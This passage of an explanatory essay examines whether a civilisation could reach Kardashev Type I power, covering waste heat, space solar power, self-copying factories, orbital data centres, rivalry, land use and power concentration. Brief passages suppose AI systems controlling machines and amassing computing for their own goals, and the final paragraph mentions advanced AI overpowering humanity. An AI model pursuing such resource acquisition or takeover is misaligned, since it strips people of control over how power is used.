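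Abbot and Malani dismiss this remedy because it only delays the limit if energy use keeps growing. At about 120 petawatts, fewer than four doublings above Sagan's threshold, waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so a shade could not offset any more. A civilisation that stopped at 10 petawatts would avoid this problem, but it would have to maintain the shade for as long as it used that much power. The heat would also still be concentrated where people released it. If they released all of it on land, it would average 67 watts per square metre of land.

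Sending the heat into space would be hard. *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a post on Murphy's blog Do the Math, explains that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is low-grade and only a little of it can be turned into a beam. Radiators emit more heat per square metre when they are hotter. At 100 °C, a radiator gives off about 1,100 watts per square metre, so shedding 10 petawatts would take about 9 million square kilometres of radiators even if the air let all the infrared through, which it does not. Pumping the heat up from 15 °C to 100 °C would also add at least 30 per cent to the amount the radiators had to shed.

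Removing greenhouse gases would help heat escape. But offsetting 20 watts per square metre would require halving the carbon dioxide concentration roughly five times, from about 430 parts per million to 13, which is far too little for most plants to grow.

Cowern and Ahn suggest generating electricity from the temperature difference between warm surface water and the cold deep ocean, which would carry heat downwards. At the 6 per cent efficiency they assume, supplying 10 petawatts would require drawing 167 petawatts of heat from the surface, more than the Earth absorbs from sunlight. On a smaller scale, the method might cool the planet until the heat came back up.

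Greater efficiency would reduce a civilisation's waste heat only if it led the civilisation to use less power. If it went on using 10 petawatts, all of that power would still become heat. Keeping waste heat to 2 petawatts would mean getting the same benefits from a fifth of the energy, and many machines have less room for improvement than that. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) puts refrigerators and heat pumps within a factor of two or three of their theoretical limits, and Murphy's later article gives a factor of three for LED lamps.

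Computing has far more room for efficiency gains. According to Zhu and Zhu's second paper, chips release about 100,000 times as much heat per operation as the theoretical minimum, though that minimum applies only to very slow computing. A civilisation of machines that mostly think might therefore do an enormous amount of thinking with much less than 10 petawatts, but it would then fall short of Type I.

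The remaining option is to use the energy away from the Earth. At least 8 of the 10 petawatts would have to be used elsewhere to limit the heating here to that from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and 98 per cent to limit the warming to about 0.3 °C. The industries that used the power would have to move too, because any energy they sent back would end up as heat on the Earth.

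## Moving energy use off the planet

Sagan's threshold of 10^16 watts includes power used anywhere, so humanity could in principle pass it by using more power in space and no more on the ground than it does now. The Sun emits 38 billion times that much power, so sunlight would not run short. The difficulty is getting enough equipment into space.

### How much equipment it would take

A panel in space can face the Sun all the time. If it turns 25 per cent of the 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre into electricity, it delivers 340 watts per square metre, compared with 40 for Binder's panel at a sunny site on the ground. Supplying 10^16 watts would take about 29 million square kilometres of panels, nearly the area of Africa.

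Solar panels placed directly between the Earth and the Sun would block almost a quarter of our sunlight. In low orbit, where the Earth fills more than a quarter of the surrounding view, much of the satellites' heat could still reach it. Beaming the power down by microwave, the original idea behind solar power satellites, would also heat the Earth, so both the panels and the industries using their power would have to be well away from it.

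The mass depends on what is attached to the panels. The table compares three designs and gives the time needed to launch each at a million tonnes a year.

| Equipment for 10^16 W near the Earth's distance from the Sun | Mass | Launch time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's plastic film alone, if it worked in space | 2.9 billion tonnes | 2,900 years |
| Iron collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre | 115 billion tonnes | 115,000 years |
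| Satellites with panels, chips and radiators | 410 billion tonnes | 410,000 years |

The last row comes from a scenario in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), in which 1,095 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket carry about 4 gigawatts of computing. At 150 tonnes a launch, that is 24 watts per kilogram. Reaching 10^16 watts at that rate would take 2.7 billion launches. Burning the methane for those launches would add more than twice as much carbon dioxide to the air as it now holds, unless the methane was made with carbon taken from the air. Most of the equipment for a Type I civilisation in space would have to be made there.

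### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group worked out how a factory on the Moon might copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published the results in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The group imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use lunar rock to build a complete copy of itself in a year. The chapter on the factory, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes a plant that people could reprogram remotely to make other products, and whose copies could make further copies.

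If the factories doubled their mass every year, an initial 100 tonnes would grow to 107 billion tonnes in 30 years. They could then switch to making collectors and produce roughly the mass in the table's second row within another year. Starting with a million tonnes would cut the number of doublings from 30 to 17.

The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) gives an even faster estimate. Its 37-ton lunar installation includes a chemical plant that processes 40 times its own mass of rock a year. The installation could copy its main parts in 90 days: the chemical plant, a machine shop and a mass driver (an electric catapult that throws material into space). Thirty doublings at that pace would take less than eight years.

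At this scale, the factories would have to make almost all of their own parts, not just the main ones. Engineers call the share of its own parts that a factory can make its closure. If 1 per cent of 115 billion tonnes had to come from Earth, launching it would take more than a thousand years at a million tonnes a year. If the factories imported only the most advanced chips, and these made up 0.01 per cent of the mass, launching them at the same rate would take about 12 years.

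The NASA group thought full closure was plausible, but acknowledged that to prove it, someone would have to list every screw, spring and washer in the factory and show that the factory could make them all from raw rock within a year. The group urged NASA to start on a laboratory model immediately and to have the lunar factory running early in the twenty-first century. Nobody has yet built a factory that makes all its own parts from raw rock.

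### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of fast growth in space is by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They studied whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. In their most demanding case with small probes, the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's energy output. To collect that energy, machines would use material from the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

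The work goes in a cycle:

1. One square kilometre of panels on Mercury provides the first power. Sunlight there is about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the system delivers a third of it, or 3 gigawatts.
2. A tenth of the energy throws rock into space, at 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on refining the rock or is lost.
3. Half of the rock becomes collectors with an average mass of 3.9 kilograms per square metre.
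4. It takes five years to turn the rock into collectors and put them in the right orbits. They then beam their power back to Mercury so that the machines can dig faster.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years.

Power would double roughly 50 times over the whole project, or once every seven or eight months rather than every five years. In five years, the first square kilometre of collectors would supply enough energy to lift 5 million tonnes of rock, which would make about 670 square kilometres of collectors. A collector would take less than three days to generate the energy used to make it, so processing and transport account for nearly all of the doubling time.

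The project would reach Sagan's threshold early. Near Mercury, this would take only 3.3 million square kilometres of collectors, about the area of India, weighing 13 billion tonnes. The swarm would reach that size after about 22 doublings, or some 14 years at the average pace. Seventeen years later it would be capturing a large part of the Sun's output. If growth like this is possible, a civilisation would only pass through Type I on its way to Type II.

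The blogger thequantummilkman criticises this part of the paper in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat is certainly a serious difficulty. Lifting most of Mercury in four years takes about 2 × 10^22 watts. If just 1 per cent of that became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach more than 2,000 °C to radiate it away, which would melt rock and iron. The last stages would therefore have to go far more slowly. But this hardly affects a Type I civilisation. Using 10^16 watts on Mercury would add about 130 watts of heat per square metre, much less than the planet already receives from the Sun.

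A more relevant weakness is that the calculation tracks only the energy from the collectors and assumes that the mines, refineries and launchers multiply just as quickly. Building them would slow growth considerably, as it does in Binder's solar design for the Earth.

The 31 years also start only when the technology is ready. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and AI to become available within "the next few millennia". They assume that people can eventually copy anything found in nature and that any task can be automated. Epoch AI considers the paper a striking piece of exploratory engineering, which tries to work out what known physics allows before anyone can build it.

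Only some of the necessary technology exists today. Solar panels work well in space, engineers have beamed kilowatts by microwave over a kilometre or so on the ground, and laboratories have built small mass drivers. No spacecraft has made a soft landing on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg think a small government mining project there is already plausible, but that it would be expensive and is unlikely to happen.

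### What SpaceX plans

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application as calling the system the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", with no mention of Type I.

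The FCC approved SpaceX's plan for up to one million orbital data centers on 25 November 2026. The approval is partial because the FCC put off deciding some of the application (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute*, 2026). SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, half of the satellites by 2038 and all of them by 2040 (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). Astronomers and space-safety specialists are worried about collisions, burning debris and interference with telescopes (*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

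The satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, would each measure 70 to 75 metres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). A generous upper limit on the power from a million of them is 1.9 terawatts, assuming each is a square of solar panels 75 metres on each side, with 25 per cent efficiency. This is a tenth of what humanity uses now and would raise the Kardashev index from 0.728 to 0.732. A Type II civilisation would need 200 trillion times the satellites' output.

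SpaceX says in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that reusable rockets like Starship could put "millions of tons" into orbit each year. That would be far too little to launch all the equipment for a Type I civilisation from the ground, but plenty to launch seed factories.

Starship is a long way from this. Forethought reports that it had flown 11 times by early 2026. SpaceX had reused one booster, the lower stage, but had not yet caught or reused the upper stage, which has to survive temperatures above 1,400 °C on its way down. The rocket was still making test flights in November. Existing approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration limit it to 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing.

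Reuse matters so much because each Starship costs $90 million to build, by Forethought's estimate. Launching currently costs about $1,500 per kilogram. A Starship thrown away after each flight would lower this to about $475, one reused ten times to $93, and one reused 25 times to $51. Reuse cannot lower it below about $13, the cost of propellant and ground operations. Even at that price, launching the 410 billion tonnes in the table would cost more than forty times what the world economy produces in a year.

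### Whether computing in orbit makes sense

Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". Forethought is sceptical about the date but not the idea. The main attraction is energy, since a solar panel in an orbit that stays in sunlight produces three to five times as much electricity as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Forethought estimates that solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth once launches cost about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than every current source on Earth at about $50 per kilogram.

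A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Forethought calculates that carbon-fibre radiators at 20 to 40 °C could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would keep cooling to between 2 and 5 per cent of the total cost of an orbital data centre. The radiators on the International Space Station shed just 13 watts per kilogram, but the ammonia leaves them at about −40 °C, and a warmer radiator gives off far more heat. Critics often say that cooling would make orbital data centres impossible, and nobody has flown radiators like the carbon-fibre ones at the necessary scale. The most pessimistic estimates that Forethought found put radiators at 60 per cent of a satellite's mass.

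Repairs look like a bigger problem. In one large cluster on Earth, about 9 per cent of the chips failed each year, and technicians replaced them. In orbit nobody would replace them, so a data centre would lose about 38 per cent of its computing power in five years. Links between satellites are also too slow for training the largest AI models, although orbital data centres would work well for answering users' questions.

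Forethought estimates that a gigawatt of computing would cost $37.6 billion over five years with a grid connection on Earth. In space, it would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, with the cheaper cases also assuming lighter equipment. Chips account for $25.6 billion in every case, so even free launches could not make computing in space dramatically cheaper.

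The research firm SemiAnalysis is less optimistic about timing. Its *To boldly go the case for space datacenters* says that computing in orbit costs several times more than on Earth today. Semafor's *The case for space data centers* (2026) reports the firm's estimates as about four times as much now and about 30 per cent more by the early 2030s, with orbit becoming cost-effective around 2040. In Forethought's most cautious case, orbit is also nearly 30 per cent more expensive than Earth, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about how soon launches will get cheap. SpaceX itself has told investors that the technology is unproven and may never be profitable, according to a Reuters report relayed in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

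All of these estimates assume an ordinary economy. Capable robots could replace failed chips in orbit and build rockets more cheaply. Forethought expects orbital data centres to remain unimportant until at least 2030, and its model leaves out very capable AI. It speculates that such AI might speed up the move into space, but that an economy that needed energy quickly might use non-renewable sources instead.

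The second possibility seems more likely at first, and solar power on the ground would have a similar advantage. People already know how to build power plants on Earth, and robots might do it very quickly. An economy with solar panels across the deserts could send millions of tonnes of factories to the Moon, skipping many of the early doublings there. Building the first factory that could copy itself would probably be the slow part.

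### Why nobody has seen a Dyson swarm

If a civilisation can go from a square kilometre of panels to a Dyson swarm in decades, older civilisations elsewhere might have built one long ago. Telescopes could detect a swarm's waste heat as infrared. Project Hephaistos, a search led by astronomers in Sweden, screened about five million stars and reported seven candidates in 2024. Radio observations soon suggested that the extra infrared from at least three of them came from distant galaxies in the background. Astronomers have not confirmed any swarm.

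Armstrong and Sandberg argue that easy travel between galaxies makes the lack of any sign of other civilisations more puzzling. Even at half the speed of light, probes that set out two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Only one civilisation, or one determined group within it, would have needed to send them. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed our galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. But they reject the conclusion that we must be alone, because people have hardly begun to look for probes or their traces.

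An advanced civilisation might also have reasons not to build anything visible. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation wanting to do as much computing as possible might lie dormant until the universe is much colder, when the same energy would allow up to 10^30 times as much computing. But nearly every civilisation would have to make the same choice for this to explain why we see no signs of any.

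The missing swarms are very weak evidence that fast growth is hard, because there may be no other civilisations to build them. Suppose there is an even chance that fast growth is easy and, independently, an even chance that some older civilisation exists among the stars astronomers have searched. Suppose also that any such civilisation would build a swarm if it could. Seeing none then lowers the chance that fast growth is easy from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. If the chance of an older civilisation there is only 1 per cent, the chance that fast growth is easy falls only to 49.7 per cent.

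The silence is even weaker evidence about Type I civilisations. One using 10^16 watts around a star like the Sun would give off waste heat equal to one part in 38 billion of the star's light, too little for any existing survey for Dyson swarms to detect. Many civilisations could have stopped growing at Type I without our having seen them.

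## Whether people would want it, permit it and control it

A civilisation able to reach Sagan's threshold might choose not to, or its neighbours might prevent it. The calculations of fast growth mostly assume that somebody wants the extra power and that nobody stops them from building the equipment.

### Who would use 500 times today's power

The United States uses roughly 9,000 watts per person, counting businesses as well as homes. If all 8.2 billion people used that much, humanity would need about 74 terawatts, four times what it uses now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the life of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Even if energy use also rose tenfold, it would have to rise about 50-fold again to reach Sagan's threshold, and few people would have a use for 50 times the houses and cars of a wealthy American. An economy that grew only to please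 consumers might therefore stop growing after three or four of the nine doublings.

The IEA expects AI to have a far smaller effect in the near future. It estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, which would add less than 0.002 to K. Most of the extra growth would be in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where a larger economy needs relatively little extra energy. But the IEA modelled AI making existing work more productive, not robots building factories, so its estimate is a poor guide to an industrial explosion.

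An automated economy could keep growing even if consumers were satisfied, because its owners could use the surplus output to build more machines. The table below is based on Binder's doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, and on the assumption that growth is proportional to the share reinvested after replacing worn-out equipment.

| Share of output reinvested | Doubling time | Time to grow 525-fold |
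|---|---|---|
| All | 10 months | 7½ years |
| Half | 20 months | 15 years |
| A fifth | 4 years | 38 years |
| A tenth | 8 years | 75 years |
| 2 per cent | 42 years | 376 years |

These times exclude construction delays and the slow first doublings, and they hold only if energy supply keeps up. Even so, people could consume nine-tenths of what the machines made and still reach Sagan's threshold within a lifetime, if somebody had a use for the rest.

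Rivalry might be the motive. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. If one country reinvested everything and an equally large rival reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after 20 months and eight times as much after five years. The rival could hardly ignore that lead, because factories can make weapons.

Rivalry does not always have this effect. The world now spends only about 2.5 per cent of its output on armed forces, and few governments make their citizens consume less in order to outgrow a neighbour. A country that tried this today would run short of workers for its new factories. If machines could do the work, a country that held back would fall much further behind its rivals. Rivals could agree to limit their growth, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles, but they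 would have to inspect ordinary factories as well as arsenals.

If AI systems controlled the machines, human demand would matter even less. More computing would help with almost any goal those systems had, and it could use a great deal of power. Suppose a server draws 12 kilowatts and does the thinking of 130 people. The power at Sagan's threshold could then run servers that do the thinking of about 100 trillion people, or roughly 13,000 for everyone alive.

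### Doing more with less

Some writers expect advanced civilisations to turn towards the very small instead. The best-known version of this idea is Barrow's scale, which ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. *Going Small* (Kottke, 2026) lists the levels, and humanity has already reached several of them. People can edit genes (Type II-minus) and design molecules (Type III-minus), and laboratories can move single atoms, which is part of Type IV-minus.

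Barrow's scale measures ability and sets no limit on power use, so a civilisation could rise on his scale and Kardashev's together. The futurist John Smart goes further in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), proposing that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", where they use space, time, energy and matter ever more densely and efficiently, until they end up in something like a black hole. He expects their radio signals to stop as they go through their own singularities. If Smart is right, a singularity might lead a civilisation away from visible expansion.

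Smart's argument relies on an analogy with embryos, which develop in much the same way within a species. Nobody knows whether civilisations share a path of development, because we have only one to examine. Greater density also does not imply lower total power. Engineers have made the parts of chips smaller and more efficient while packing more power into the same space. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the same peak power demand as 65 households.

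Whether efficiency reduces total energy use depends on how people respond to it. If each task needs half as much energy as before, total use falls only if people do fewer than twice as many tasks. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that cheaper computing has consistently led to new applications, larger models and heavier use.

The evidence from data centres supports this, although efficiency has saved a lot of energy. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that before the boom in chatbots, the work data centres did rose by 340 per cent, while their energy use rose by 20 to 70 per cent, from 200 terawatt-hours to between 240 and 340. At constant efficiency, it would have reached 880.

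More recently, efficiency and total use have both risen faster. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The number of users tripled over about a year, and many people moved to harder tasks. Generating a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes the same pattern at Meta, which found that efficiency gains encouraged new uses of AI and that its total electricity demand for AI kept rising.

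These figures show that energy use can rise even when efficiency improves tenfold, which counts against the idea that clever machines would automatically need less power. Demand might have grown anyway, so it is unclear how much of the increase efficiency caused. Data centres also still use well under 1 per cent of humanity's power, and their growth over a few years is weak evidence about whether anyone would want 10 petawatts.

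### Becker's case against endless growth

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science journalist, objects to the ambition itself. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, he argues that every exponential trend ends, either because progress gets harder or because it reaches a fixed limit. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double until they cover a pond, but Becker points out that their growth then has to stop.

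He also recalls that in 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois extrapolated from two thousand years of population growth and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They were joking about where the trend led. Growth began to slow within a few years, and a little over 8 billion people were alive when the date passed.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology reaches a limit, but expects another to take over and continue the overall trend. Becker replies that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive on time. The research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

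This is a good argument against endless growth but a weaker one against reaching Type I. Humanity uses about 0.2 per cent of the power that Sagan's threshold requires, so it would reach the threshold after its power use doubled about nine times. Becker's principle does not determine which limit growth would reach first.

In a *Q&A* interview with Takver (2026), Becker accepts Jeff Bezos's calculation that in a few hundred years, at the current growth rate, humanity would be using as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight. Becker thinks growth will have to stop long before then, and that the waste heat would otherwise boil the oceans. Bezos concludes that people should move into space so that growth can continue. *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*, a review of Becker's book, quotes Bezos as fearing a "stasis world" on Earth, with population control and energy rationing. The reviewer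 replies that settlers in space would depend on sustainable living more than anyone else.

Becker also told Takver that technology leaders use promises of future AI and fusion power as an excuse to burn fossil fuels now. He cites the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who argued that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should use the energy to develop AI that could solve the problem. This is a reason to distrust those leaders, but it isn't evidence about what machines could build. Becker's certainty that human-level AI is not coming also looks less secure now that, as Binder notes, AI systems have begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems.

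### Land, planning and consent

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that local communities have also begun to oppose new data centres, mainly over electricity prices and the environment, and that a backlog of applications is delaying grid connections and other approvals. Sagan's threshold is about 180,000 times the power that data centres used in 2025, so an attempt to reach it on Earth would affect far more people.

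Opposition can delay a project without stopping it. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site because grid connections are slow, and Becker criticises Elon Musk's company xAI for powering a data centre in Tennessee with gas plants that had no permits. Opposition may also soften if local people benefit. The IEA argues that data centres need not raise electricity prices if regulators divide the costs of new power lines fairly.

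Land would be a harder problem, and buying it fairly would not fully solve it. At 40 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar panels produces about 3.5 million kilowatt-hours a year. Even at one cent per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $35,000, compared with perhaps $1,000 for a hectare of wheat. Energy companies could therefore outbid farmers almost everywhere until food became very expensive. Many landowners would gladly sell, but their tenants would have no say, nor would herders whose families have used the land for centuries without legal title. Governments can also force owners to sell land for public projects, usually with compensation.

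Deserts are the least harmful place for panels, but people and animals live there too. A continuous plastic film would keep rain and light from the soil and kill most of what grows beneath it. It would also hold down dust, including Saharan dust whose phosphorus fertilises the Amazon rainforest. Outside the deserts, the market price would favour the panels, so only laws that put land off limits, or a decision to build elsewhere, could protect farms and forests.

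### Whether one permissive country is enough

Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation but doubts that it can stop it, because "someone would say yes." If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from developing or importing the technology, and both would always be tempted to defect.

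This is a strong argument about temptation, but a permissive country would still depend on the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that no country can make advanced chips by itself without a massive short-term loss of productivity. A commenter on the article's forum version thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start in AI of months or years, and if its neighbours neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

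Other countries would also have time to react. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's industry doubled its output every 20 months, it would take 11 years to match today's world total and another 15 to reach Sagan's threshold. It could not hide this growth, since power stations and solar fields are visible from satellites. The IEA already uses satellites to track the building of AI data centres.

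Limited land makes it even harder for one country to reach Type I on Earth. Covering Australia with solar panels would supply about 300 terawatts, or 3 per cent of Sagan's threshold. A single country would have to use the open ocean, space or an enormous number of reactors, whose heat would warm the whole planet. One permissive country might be enough to start an industrial explosion, but it could reach 10 petawatts on the Earth's surface only if the rest of the world tolerated it.

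Coordination would probably be easiest before any robot economy existed, when there would be fewer companies and chip factories to watch. Proposals in 2026 to pause or ban advanced AI would act at this stage, on the automation of thinking. Governments can move quickly when alarmed. Binder mentions that the United States restricted exports of the AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. Those controls were temporary, but a ban meant to prevent an industrial explosion would have to last as long as the technology remained tempting.

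### Why more power would not control the weather

Reaching 10^16 watts would not by itself let a civilisation control nature, despite the popular idea that it would. Controlling the weather, for example, takes knowledge as well as power.

A mature hurricane releases about 600 terawatts of heat as water vapour condenses. A Type I civilisation would use about 17 times as much power, but that alone would not let it control the storm, because almost all of the power would end up as heat and hurricanes get their energy from warm water. To weaken one, people would have to cool a large area of sea in its path, perhaps by pumping up cold water, and they would need to know days in advance where the storm was going.

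Weather is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting data grow large. If errors double every two days, an error of 0.01 °C grows in 20 days, or ten doublings, to about 10 °C, which is as large as normal variations in the weather. Instruments ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by less than a week. In practice, errors in small eddies grow much faster and spread to larger ones, so meteorologists put the limit of detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

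A small push meant to steer a storm would grow in the same way. Suppose a machine warms the air over one region by 0.1 °C, and forecasters know the original temperature to within 0.01 °C. After ten days, both the change and the error have grown 32-fold. The push has changed the temperature somewhere by 3.2 °C, and the forecasters can predict this to within about 0.3 °C. If their original error were 0.1 °C, it would also grow to 3.2 °C, and they could not tell whether they were preventing a storm or causing one. More power would allow a bigger push without improving the measurements.

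The average climate is more predictable than the weather, because it depends on how much heat the planet gains and loses. People are already changing it with less than a five-hundredth of the power needed for Type I. Controlling it deliberately depends mostly on people agreeing to do so. Becker points out that humanity has not stopped climate change even though solar power is cheaper than ever. With a sunshade, people would also have to decide who sets the temperature.

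A Type I civilisation would not have to be united. Two hostile alliances using 5 petawatts each would together reach Sagan's threshold, although each alone would have a K of only 0.97. If rivalry drove the growth in energy use, a divided Type I civilisation seems more likely than the single global culture that Kaku associates with it.

### Who would hold the power

The country that grew first might end up with nearly everything. Forethought describes how this could happen if each country's growth were hyperbolic, like Roodman's curve for the world economy:

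Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.05, the larger country produces three times as much as the smaller one after five years and 11 times as much after nine. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would still produce only twice as much.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. A country or alliance would therefore need more than half of the world's output before it could leave the others behind. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought, drawing an analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, suggests that leading in AI could raise the US share to about 70 per cent.

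The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle to dominance. Other countries can copy inventions, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn more by directing German factories than by ignoring them, so many of the new robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to keep its technology to itself. An American-led alliance might withhold technology from authoritarian countries, or a small group might withhold it from others after seizing power.

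A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. If it had 90 per cent of the world's output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, its rivals could copy all its technology and still never catch up. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a country that strong might ignore it.

A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the world. In Forethought's example, it starts with $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before competitors match its AI. To pass the $400 trillion of equipment that everyone else owns, it would have to double its equipment every month. If it doubled once a year instead, it would need almost nine years, during which any government could intervene.

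Ordinary citizens might lose influence even in the winning country. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. A state with automated factories and weapons would need neither, much as some rulers of oil-rich countries can already ignore their populations. He does not think this is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals for everyone.

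Institutions would also have less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. It recommends acting in advance to keep power from concentrating, for example by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries. It also warns that advanced AI systems might overpower humanity. In that case a Type I civilisation could still arise on Earth, but people would no longer decide how it used its energy.
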